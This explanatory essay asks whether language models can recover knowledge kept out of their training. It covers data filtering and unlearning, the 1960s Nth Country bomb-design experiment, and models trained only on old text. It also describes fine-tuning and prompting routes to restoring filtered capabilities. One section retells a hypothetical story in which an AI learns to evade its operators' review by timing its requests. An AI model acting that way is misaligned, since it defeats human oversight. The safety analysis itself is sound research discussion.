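# Whether AI systems can recover skills deliberately left out of their training

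## The question and the arguments on each side

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their developers sometimes keep a dangerous subject out of a model's training, or try to remove it afterwards, hoping to get a model that is excellent at science and programming but lacks knowledge of, for instance, biological weapons. A withheld ability is any knowledge or skill that developers have tried to exclude or remove in this way. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the training data. They removed it and trained new models from scratch on the rest.

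Leaving a dangerous subject out of training is appealing because a model can't reveal what it never learned, whereas other safeguards have to hold every time a determined user tries to get around them. But the developer still wants the model to reason well about chemistry, biology and programming. Human scientists worked out the dangerous subject from roughly that starting point, and a sufficiently able system might do it again. The developer therefore has to decide how much related science to delete, because deleting too little may let the model rebuild the missing subject, while deleting a lot removes much of what made the model worth building.

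### Where a model's abilities come from

A language model consists of an enormous number of values, called weights, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages, and a developer can leave something out at most of them.

Before training, developers collect and clean a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet. If they filter the data, they do so at this stage, deleting documents on a subject, or parts of documents, before the model processes them. In pretraining, which comes next, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. With text, it repeatedly predicts what comes next. Most of its general knowledge comes from this stage. Developers don't give the model a list of things to learn, so they can't remove a skill by deleting it from a list. The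 model's weights reflect whatever helped with prediction, including connections that no single document states.

Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of data, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, a related method, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers. A developer can leave the dangerous subject out of both kinds of training, but the model still learns general skills, such as breaking a problem into smaller steps, that it would need to work out the missing subject. Developers also use further training for unlearning, in which they try to remove knowledge that a model already has.

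A model's weights stop changing once training ends, but what it can do still depends on its prompt and tools. The prompt, which is the text a user or developer gives the model, can contain facts that the training data did not. Many systems now also search the web, run programs and keep notes as they work. Even if a developer carefully filters the training data, a model connected to a search engine may be able to recover what was left out.

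Developers also train models to decline harmful requests and run classifiers on their inputs and outputs, but neither measure changes the knowledge in the weights, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The same article describes an experimental alternative to filtering. During training, only a separate, removable group of artificial neurons learns from text on a sensitive subject such as virology, and the developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users. Anthropic has not applied the method to any of its production models. Interest in these techniques is growing, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits work on pretraining data with building strong safeguards against harmful capabilities.

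### Four ways back

Suppose a developer trains a model on the rules of chess and many texts about the middle and end of the game, but removes everything about openings, the well-studied sequences of first moves that strong players memorize. How might the model still come to open a game well?

A model trained without chess openings might work out good first moves from the rules and from general advice about bringing pieces into play and protecting the king. This is rederivation, which means reaching withheld knowledge by reasoning from what is still known. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a strict test for it. The experimenter removes a result and the material that leads to it, gives the model a set of permitted starting points, and asks for the result. An outside checker, such as software that verifies proofs, judges the answer. A correct answer does not count if the model drew on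 leftover traces of the removed material.

A model can also infer missing skills from traces left in its training data. Even after chess openings are filtered out, a commentary on move thirty may mention that White gave up a pawn on move two, or explain why Black's bishop is still shut in. Hundreds of the remaining game records may begin from positions that only certain openings produce. When such hints are scattered across many training documents and none appear in the prompt, researchers call this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning. A better filter could in principle catch the hints, but it could not rule out rederivation from the rules of chess, which any chess model has to learn.

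A model might also regain a withheld ability through fine-tuning on new or related data, which is called relearning. For example, after fine-tuning on a few hundred complete chess games, the model may learn openings far faster than a newcomer to chess would, either because its knowledge of the middle game carries over or because an earlier attempt at unlearning had only hidden the openings.

Composition means combining separately learned skills to do a task that nobody taught as a whole. Suppose one set of exercises taught the model to judge which side a position favours, and another taught it to list the positions it can reach within a few moves. By combining these skills, the model can play openings soundly even though no exercise covered them. Composition and rederivation have no sharp boundary, and a single case can involve both. But rederivation produces knowledge, such as which first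 moves are best and why, whereas composition produces a performance that the model may be unable to explain.

None of this applies when a model looks the answer up, for example by searching the web for chess openings or finding a table of them in its prompt. Its success then shows that the information was available and that the model could use it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models with filtered training data did well on questions about the filtered subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They remarked in a footnote that search tools would probably give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could run the same search without the model. Kyle O'Brien has since called that a mistake. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (autumn 2026), O'Brien wrote that the judgment had relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025, and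 reported that AI agents that automate experiments had been a great help, even to someone who already knew how to program.

An intermediate case is a prompt that contains twenty complete games but no commentary, so the model has to work out the principles itself. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a fact or skill from text in the prompt with no change to its weights. How far it counts as recovery depends on how much of the answer the prompt already contained.

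### Why omission might fail

The argument that leaving a subject out will not work needs three premises:

1. The withheld ability follows from what the model retains, together with what it can observe.
2. The system can find the route at an affordable cost.
3. Something prompts it to look.

There are good arguments that AI systems can recover skills left out of their training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) attributes the danger to "latent information", because people can assemble many dangerous things from training data that is innocuous or has important legitimate uses. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, make the point by separating knowledge from capabilities. A piece of knowledge, such as a particular fact, is fairly localised, so a developer can hope to find and remove it. But a capability arises from many pieces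 working together, perhaps from several fields, so there may be no single thing to remove. Their examples include a model that rebuilds security exploits from basic programming concepts, though they offer this as an argument and report no experiment in which a model did it.

The main objection is that much of what makes a subject dangerous consists of facts that could have been otherwise, which reasoning alone cannot establish. A chess model can work out that a certain reply to White's first move is sound, but not that players call it the Sicilian Defence. The same limit applies to experimental results, which matter much more than names. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge close to a dangerous subject that researchers test in its place. One of their sample questions is about which mutations turned up in a particular animal study, and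 a system without that paper would have to repeat the study to answer it. The system might also lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The objection is weakest in programming, where a system can run its code and see at once what happens, and strongest where every observation requires a laboratory.

Even when an answer follows from what the model retains, finding it may take too much time or money. In chess, White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 possible sequences after one move each. After three moves each, there are about 119 million. Good players use general principles to rule out most moves, and a system with better judgement likewise has less left to search, so the expense falls as models improve. The expense also depends on how easily the system can check a guess. A proof checker can reject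 thousands of wrong attempts for very little money, but a system that must test each candidate in a wet laboratory will run out of budget long before it has tried every possibility.

A model trained without game openings may never try to work them out unless someone prompts it. Nothing in its training identifies openings as a subject to study, and it can keep playing without trying to improve them as long as nobody complains. This objection offers little reassurance about deliberate misuse, because a person who wants the withheld skill can ask for it. It matters more for a system that pursues a goal by itself, where nobody wants it to acquire the skill and some people may be relying on its absence.

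### Recombination, and a model with "no basis"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, addressed that last situation in 2023. Soares wrote about deception, which developers might hope to train out of a system, and claimed that useful general patterns of thought recombine into unwanted ones, even when each pattern is harmless and training never rewarded the combination.

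The argument takes the form of a story about an AI system that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its training has punished deception so thoroughly that internal mechanisms cut off any thought leading towards it. The system notices that long instructions bring long delays. This happens because human operators stop to review them, and the system's training has blocked it from thinking about how to avoid review. But it can still treat the delays as an unexplained obstacle, and dealing with obstacles is an ordinary, useful habit. So it restates the problem as an abstract network of points and weighted connections, the format in which it solves strategy games and routing problems, and searches for a solution by brute force. The solution it finds is to send a dozen or so small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. In effect, the system has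 learned to avoid review without taking any step that looked like deception.

Soares concluded that developers can train a system to avoid openly deceptive thoughts without making it much less capable, but that training it not to recombine useful patterns in new ways would cripple it, because recombination is a large part of intelligence. Soares allowed that developers who understood a system's thinking well enough might catch the bad combinations as they formed, but thought this would take far more understanding than people expected.

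The story is invented, and Soares called it unlikely and too specific. It also assumes much of what a critic of omission would have to prove. The system already has the records it needs, so it isn't missing any contingent facts, and it has recently received extra computing power, so it can search by brute force. The story does illustrate how a search could begin without anyone asking for it. Deception also differs from withheld knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works poorly against propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model can display these without any precise knowledge. They expect filtering to work better on scientific and engineering facts, which are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. Deception looks more like a propensity. A reader replying to O'Brien nevertheless applied Soares's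 reasoning to filtered models, arguing that the machinery for reconstructing harmful knowledge is the same machinery that makes a model useful elsewhere. That is plausible for the reasoning, but this machinery would not supply the missing facts.

Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is much more hopeful. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* stayed well behind an unfiltered model even after heavy fine-tuning on the missing subject. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper said that because the knowledge was absent from the start, the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

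Taken literally, this claim goes further than the experiment. The models were small and, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, not competitive with others of their size, and the tests measured factual knowledge. The results are good evidence about relearning but weak evidence about what a powerful reasoner could derive. Casper also co-authored *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, which warns that models may rebuild what developers remove. The two positions are compatible if "basis" means the specific facts, but a newspaper reader is unlikely to read it that way. O'Brien now worries that the filtering paper was "too rosy" and expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". That worry is mainly about attackers who fine-tune a model or put the missing material in its prompt, and much less about a model that works everything out unaided.

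### Counting the cost

Developers need to know how much data, computation, time or outside help it would take to recover a withheld ability. Asking only whether recovery is possible is not useful, because people discovered the dangerous subject once, and a person or an AI system with unlimited time and laboratories could discover it again. Measuring the resources needed also allows a comparison between cases that otherwise have little in common.

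Researchers often measure the effort needed to recover a skill in fine-tuning steps, the small successive adjustments to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues warn against reading too much into their own total of 10,000, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more for very little money. They think the real obstacle may be good data, which a measure of computation alone would leave out. The proxy datasets and tests they used cost their makers more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

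Measuring computation can also overstate how well filtering works. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that deleting short fragments of text, instead of whole documents, produced a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on the filtered subject in its largest models, and that filtering became more effective as models grew. Anthropic likewise found that the gap between models with and without a removable module widened with size, across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Both results seem to contradict the fear that better models will recover missing skills more easily. But the slowdown concerns computation spent on training, and Anthropic measured how well its models predicted text, not how well they did practical tasks. A large model could be very slow to learn a subject from the little that remains in its training data and still quickly reason its way to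 part of it when someone asks.

A failed attempt to recover a skill does not show how much a better-equipped attempt could recover. O'Brien and colleagues say that other methods might well outdo their own attacks. The effort needed also changes unevenly over time. A stronger model may need fewer guesses to find a derivation, but the result of an unpublished experiment remains as hard to obtain as before unless someone publishes it.

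## Three physicists asked to design a secret weapon from public sources

Governments tried to keep physicists from learning how to build a nuclear weapon long before developers tried anything similar with language models. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed such weapons for the United States, asked newly qualified physicists to design an atomic bomb from public sources alone, to learn how much protection the secrecy gave. France had become the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, and American officials worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever came next, so the project was named the Nth Country Experiment. In effect, it tested whether people could rederive the knowledge withheld from them.

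### The ground rules

David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates and worked on the project half time. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left for other work at the laboratory. None of them had worked on weapons. The *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), edited by the veteran Livermore weapons designer James Frank, includes their own account of what they knew beforehand. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had learned parts of it for his thesis. He knew roughly how a fission bomb works and remembered an exhibit that modelled a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had taken one course in experimental nuclear physics and knew nothing about explosives except that one was called TNT.

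The laboratory withheld all classified information and took great care not to give hints. Because the three worked among people who knew the answers, every exchange about the design had to be in writing. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explain in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that this prevented leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Staff never volunteered information. Frank compared them to the New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

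Some hints got through anyway, and the physicists wrote them down. They speculated about a colleague's paperweight, probably only because it sat on a desk in a weapons laboratory, and avoided asking what it was. When a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had gone out too early, they concluded that the seminar's subject was important to the laboratory. They remarked that the conversations they recorded would not have counted as leaks if the speakers had known nothing about weapons. Such hints are informative only to someone who knows where they came from, as are the traces left in filtered training data.

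The physicists could read anything unclassified. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Selden describes going through the library subject by subject and finding useful publications by chance. Dobson says such information greatly reduced the number of preliminary experiments they would have needed.

When the physicists wanted an experiment or a long calculation, they specified it in writing, and Livermore staff sent back a result using only information and techniques from the open literature. The staff stood in for the laboratories of an imaginary country, and at least one of the experiments was never physically carried out. The physicists were also to assume that any material could be made into any shape, so they didn't have to work out how to manufacture the parts.

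The laboratory had planned on one year, but the physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after two and a half years. They had done about three person-years of work, nearly half of it documentation. They had a complete early design after a year and a half, and thought they could finish some remaining calculations in a month or two. Those calculations took most of another year and brought them to a new level of understanding. They wrote that if they had known this, they would have submitted a design based on what they already understood. They also put off some requests to avoid looking foolish, and later said that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem.

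### Whether the design would have worked

Livermore "tested" the bomb in April 1967 without building or exploding anything, and the supervising committee baked a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Any judgment of whether the design would have worked therefore rests on calculation, and censors have removed most of the details. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reviewed the design for Frank's report. Their computer programs, which the designers had not been allowed to use, gave different figures, and they thought confidence in the predicted explosive power was unwarranted. Part of their critique dealt with an earlier version of the design.

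The historian Alex Wellerstein read the censored report and found no evidence of success. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) called it unwarranted, and perhaps misleading, to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Dobson remembered Frank telling them that the bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima", but Wellerstein pointed out that the phrase is vague and that Dobson was recalling it decades later. He guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb.

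Documents released later make it more likely that the design would have worked. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, released a transcript in which Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded and that this fact was not secret. It also released a State Department notice that mentions "a workable nuclear weapons design", but the official who wrote it had attended one of the project's briefings, so the notice adds little independent support. Livermore probably expected a substantial explosion but didn't trust the designers' estimate of its size. The designers had some nuclear knowledge, and nobody without access to classified information can check that their bomb would have worked, so the popular version of the story goes further than the evidence. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), for example, describes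 three researchers "with no nuclear knowledge" who could design a working bomb.

### What kept the cost down

The physicists needed only three person-years to recover one of the most closely guarded secrets of the century, in large part because of the conditions of the experiment. They already had years of training from their doctorates. They could read technical papers in unfamiliar fields, judge which ones to trust and set up a calculation. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

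Although the weapon was secret, most of the science around it was public. Since 1945, scientists had published a great deal on explosives, shock waves and reactors. The three physicists could therefore find measurements and other facts in the library that they could never have worked out by reasoning alone.

The written answers saved the physicists from having to build laboratories and repeat failed experiments. The answers may also have given them some outside expertise. Livermore's staff used only public information, but predicting an experiment's result takes judgement, and theirs came from designing real weapons.

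The three physicists also listed among their advantages the knowledge that a bomb was possible. The wartime scientists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first bombs, had not known this. Such knowledge saves effort because researchers who hit an obstacle can work on solving it without wondering whether the whole project is hopeless. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives national examples in *Knowing Machines*. The Soviet government funded only modest research until the American bombs of 1945 showed that such a weapon was feasible, and then made it a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build one. Knowing what had worked also narrowed the search, because later programmes could concentrate on one material and one type of bomb.

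### The case for uninvention

MacKenzie wrote that chapter with Graham Spinardi, a colleague at the University of Edinburgh, and its main argument supports the opposite conclusion. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version from 1995, they argue that building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in the people who have it. They say that if nobody designed or built a weapon for about two generations, that knowledge could die out, and the world could in that sense uninvent the bomb. The textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again.

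MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence begins at Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. So knowing the physics was not enough, though MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of what was missing may have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering.

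MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said these only approximated an explosion. They adjusted the programs against real tests, and counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured power came within 25 percent of it. Newcomers needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put the necessary judgement into a classified textbook and given up. Older staff recalled that during a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, people grew more confident in their calculations even though they had no new explosions to check them against. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that many designers opposed a test ban, which gave them an interest in saying such things, and that most had worked on sophisticated weapons that leave little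 room for error. But colleagues who favoured a ban also said that tacit knowledge mattered.

Other countries' programmes provide the third kind of evidence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy the bomb and took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Officials wondered why their leader asked for as many as 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain, which had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos, also began by copying, but took five years and ended up with a different design. American officials said that Pakistan received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master part of it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from abroad, but had too few skilled people and no finished design by 1991.

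The timings are weak evidence because nearly all these countries also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The difficulties engineers had while working from a good description are better evidence, because a missing description can't explain them. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, although most of those countries had little or no contact with experienced designers, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against the argument. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed even though its staff could read the Los Alamos files, but they had deliberately tried something new.

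MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore claim only that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. People would still know that a bomb is possible, nuclear power and other industries would preserve some of the skills, and someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons programme, alongside changes to its materials and institutions.

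### A drawing and a bomb

The experiment and the uninvention argument conflict much less than they seem to. Livermore asked for a design, and its rules excluded fabrication, the stage where the Soviet and British programmes had struggled most. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a country needs for a bomb, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden needed none of these. According to an estimate in Frank's report, the plant for producing plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including several hundred salaries. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

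MacKenzie and Spinardi hold that even a drawing depends on judgement that people acquire from tests and experienced colleagues. The three physicists had neither, yet if Frank's comparison with Hiroshima was right, reading and calculation were enough for a basic bomb. Eby and Germain's critique suggests that the designers had no good way to know how far to trust their own numbers. That would matter a great deal to a government that wants a dependable weapon, and less to someone content with any large explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that simpler weapons leave more room for error. The remaining dispute is over how much judgement a basic design requires, which the public evidence can't settle.

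### From physicists to language models

The physicists worked mainly by gathering scattered publications from several fields and calculating from them. A language model can do the same, and it starts out trained on far more text than they had read. Developers who filter out documents about a weapon but keep the related science put the model in the same position as the Livermore physicists, who were able to produce at least a plausible design from that science.

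A model also usually has evidence that a solution exists, which a system working on an unsolved problem lacks. Filtering out technical documents about a weapon does not remove every mention of it from history books and news reports, and even if it did, a user who asks for the design would reveal that one exists.

The laboratory's help is harder to reproduce. Outside programming, a model that works only with text can't get experiments run unless the user runs them. The physicists also had the advantage of having all done experimental work for their doctorates, which gave them practical experience of how measurements go wrong. A model has learned about this only from text, and laboratory trials involving AI help to test how much that matters.

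Person-years are also a less meaningful measure of effort for a machine. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, each trying a different approach, so three person-years of reading and calculation need not take long, although extra copies don't shorten a physical experiment.

It is also much harder to tell whether knowledge was really withheld from a model. Dobson and Selden could list what they knew at the start and record each hint in a notebook. Nobody can make such a list for a model trained on trillions of words, so when it answers correctly, it may have worked out the answer or seen it in training.

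## Language models trained only on old text

The Livermore physicists had a technical library and a staff who answered their questions about experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2008 that a good enough mind could do without nearly all of that. Nobody can test this claim directly, but researchers have begun to test a weaker version by training language models only on text from before a chosen date and checking whether the models can reach ideas that people had after that date.

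### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky made the argument in a short story, *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, transmitting about one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have roughly four million bits, which physicists eventually interpret as a picture of objects in another universe. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. The physicists propose laws of motion for that universe after the second picture, revise them after the third, and find that the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. To avoid fooling themselves, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows of a picture and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

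Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, and might guess it from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

The reasoning starts from a rule in probability theory that one bit of evidence can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they were. Twenty bits could therefore narrow a million equally likely theories down to one, and a webcam image contains millions of bits. The laws of physics are also short when written as equations, so an ideal reasoner that considered every possible law and favored simpler ones might reach the right law early. This ideal, known as Solomonoff induction, would need unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky uses it only as an upper limit, to show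 how far below it human science operates. If real systems could get near that limit, withholding documents would achieve very little, because almost any scrap of data about the world could replace them.

The blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that most of those bits are useless. Three frames can show that an apple speeds up as it falls, but not why. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might speed up by nature until something stops them. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, also fits, but a reasoner that prefers simple theories would rank it low because it requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

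A video of two falling apples even counts as evidence against Newton's law of gravity, since the apples don't visibly move towards each other. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built balance, heavy balls and a case to keep out draughts. A webcam also can't show whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube or not at all. Evidence for general relativity is even harder to observe. It came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from the Sun bending starlight by a smaller angle than that. titotal illustrated the post with an apple and a field of grass, and admitted near the end that both were computer graphics, made with software that used neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

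titotal is convincing about which theory the frames would justify, and less so about which theories a superintelligence could think of. Yudkowsky had allowed that general relativity might not be the leading hypothesis. titotal considers that reading and answers that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. For someone trying to recover withheld knowledge, titotal's standard is the relevant one, because a list of a thousand candidate laws is of little use without the measurements that pick out the true one. But titotal also concedes that no real AI system would be so starved of data. A language model trained on scientific papers already has Cavendish's result and centuries of astronomy.

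### A library that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that gives the model much more to start with. He asked whether a model trained on data up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

General relativity is a good test case because Einstein needed few new measurements. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit since the mid-nineteenth century, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out the necessary geometry at about the same time, so everything a derivation requires was plausibly in print. Part of the derivation was also in print, because Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907 and used it in 1911 to calculate how far the Sun should bend starlight. A model that derived the theory would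 therefore be finishing work that Einstein had begun in its training data, though this would still be a remarkable achievement.

A date limit is stricter than the filters developers use on dangerous subjects. A clean cutoff in 1911, for example, removes every mention of general relativity, including any statement that such a theory exists, whereas the Livermore physicists knew that a bomb was possible.

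### A model from 1930 writes Python

Levine and colleagues released their own date-limited model, talkie-1930, in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. To isolate the effect of the text, they also trained a twin on modern web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computation. On average the twin did better on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in numeracy and basic language understanding.

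talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because physicists had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by the end of 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest other targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1935 helicopter patent. What they have tried so far is programming, which talkie should know nothing about, since its training data predate the digital computer.

Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems that a computer can mark. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the problem. The model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one attempt worked. This standard is lenient, because a model that gets a problem right only once in a hundred tries, on average, has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100. It is still reasonable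 for estimating what a patient user could extract, provided the user can easily recognise a working program, as programmers often can.

Even on these terms, the old-text models did far worse than models trained on web data, which included code. The old-text models' only correct programs were single simple lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples. Performance improved with model size, but slowly.

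The best published solution decodes a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt contained a complete encoding function and an instruction to write the matching decoding function. The encoding function numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5, and wraps round to the start if the total passes 25. The letter *y* is number 24, so adding 5 gives 29, which wraps round to 3, the letter *d*. To decode *d*, a program has to subtract 5 from 3, which gives −2, and wrap round to 24. talkie correctly reproduced the encoding function with the plus sign changed to a minus sign.

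Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, though they note that it took a one-character edit. The mathematics was not new in 1930. Ciphers of this kind go back to Julius Caesar, and old arithmetic books explain that subtraction undoes addition. The prompt supplied nearly all of the notation that talkie lacked. Swapping a plus for a minus is also one of the first changes that guessing would produce, and the model had 100 attempts. The share of attempts that got the sign right would help to distinguish understanding from luck. At most, the example shows a model transferring an old idea into an unfamiliar notation, which is far short of rederiving computer science.

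Talkie's lack of programming experience was easier to repair with new training data. In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer who goes by ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of software agents at work and tested it on 446 real software bugs. It fixed 4.48 percent of them. Its web-trained twin fixed 5.75 percent after the same fine-tuning, but the margins of error are wide, so the two may be about equally good. Both scores are poor, so the comparison is weak evidence about skilled programming. Still, a large set of examples nearly erased the difference here, and if one could erase it fully, six months of careful exclusion would not be worthwhile.

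### GPT-1900 and its judge

Michael Hla's project, Machina Mirabilis, came closer to what Hassabis had in mind. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then gave the model experimental evidence to see whether it would reach ideas from later physics, and trained it further using an AI judge's scores of its answers. The model had some partial successes, though Hla had doubts about how much they meant.

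Those doubts are reasonable, because an AI judge trained on modern text has been exposed to later discoveries. If it gives higher scores to answers that resemble modern physics, each round of training moves the model a little closer to modern physics. The scores may therefore give the model information about relativity even if it never receives a sentence about it. Livermore's rule about written answers guarded against the same kind of hint.

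GPT-1900 also seems too weak for us to learn much about reasoning from its successes or failures. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared several date-limited models on school science questions, most of which offer four choices. On the harder set, the version of GPT-1900 without further training scored 23.9 percent, about the score expected from random guessing. talkie scored 35.6 percent. A modern model with 4 billion weights, less than a third as many as talkie, scored 51.6 percent.

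The wording of the questions accounts for some of this weakness. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the style of the 1800s, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth, GPT-1900's score rose from 32 to 36 percent, while the modern model's fell from 66 to 54. The modern model still did much better on the rewritten questions.

### Leaks from the future

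Keeping modern text out of an old-text model's training data is hard, although Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of contamination "by construction". When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an earlier version of their own model, talkie, with 7 billion weights, named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, even though he took office more than two years after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues report that the 13-billion version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They had used a program to remove anachronistic documents from the training data, but it missed some. Modern text can get in when a document is misdated or an old book has a recent introduction or footnotes.

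Luo and colleagues traced leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, to dates in the library catalogue. The model's training data were supposed to end in 1913, but it had information about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue usually dates a book by its year of printing, but it can date a journal by the year the series began. A journal founded in 1890 could therefore pass the filter with all its volumes, including those from the 1960s. Leaks from journals are especially damaging to a test of scientific discovery because scientists publish their discoveries there.

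To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked each model about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The version of talkie trained for conversation gave correct information about only 0.9 percent of the 1,025 events after its cutoff. This is weak evidence against leakage, because the same model was correct on only 53 percent of events from before the cutoff, and TypewriterLM on about 20 percent. Models that recall so little of what they were supposed to learn will also fail to reveal much of what they learned by accident. Luo and colleagues similarly note that they found leaks mainly in the models with the best recall. A general history quiz also can't show whether the data include a stray article on curved space, which would undermine Hassabis's test far more than leaked facts about presidents.

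Poor transcription is another problem. All of talkie's text came from paper, and the older programs that convert scanned pages into text make frequent mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcribers are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. Transcription errors probably affect equations more than prose, since the older programs handle only simple layouts well and one wrong symbol can make a derivation useless.

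Training a model to hold conversations gives modern ideas another way in. Levine and colleagues took talkie's first example questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists like those in a modern web article. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by allowing only answers built from the words of an old source passage, plus a few grammatical words, but they still used modern models to write some of the questions and select the best question-answer pairs.

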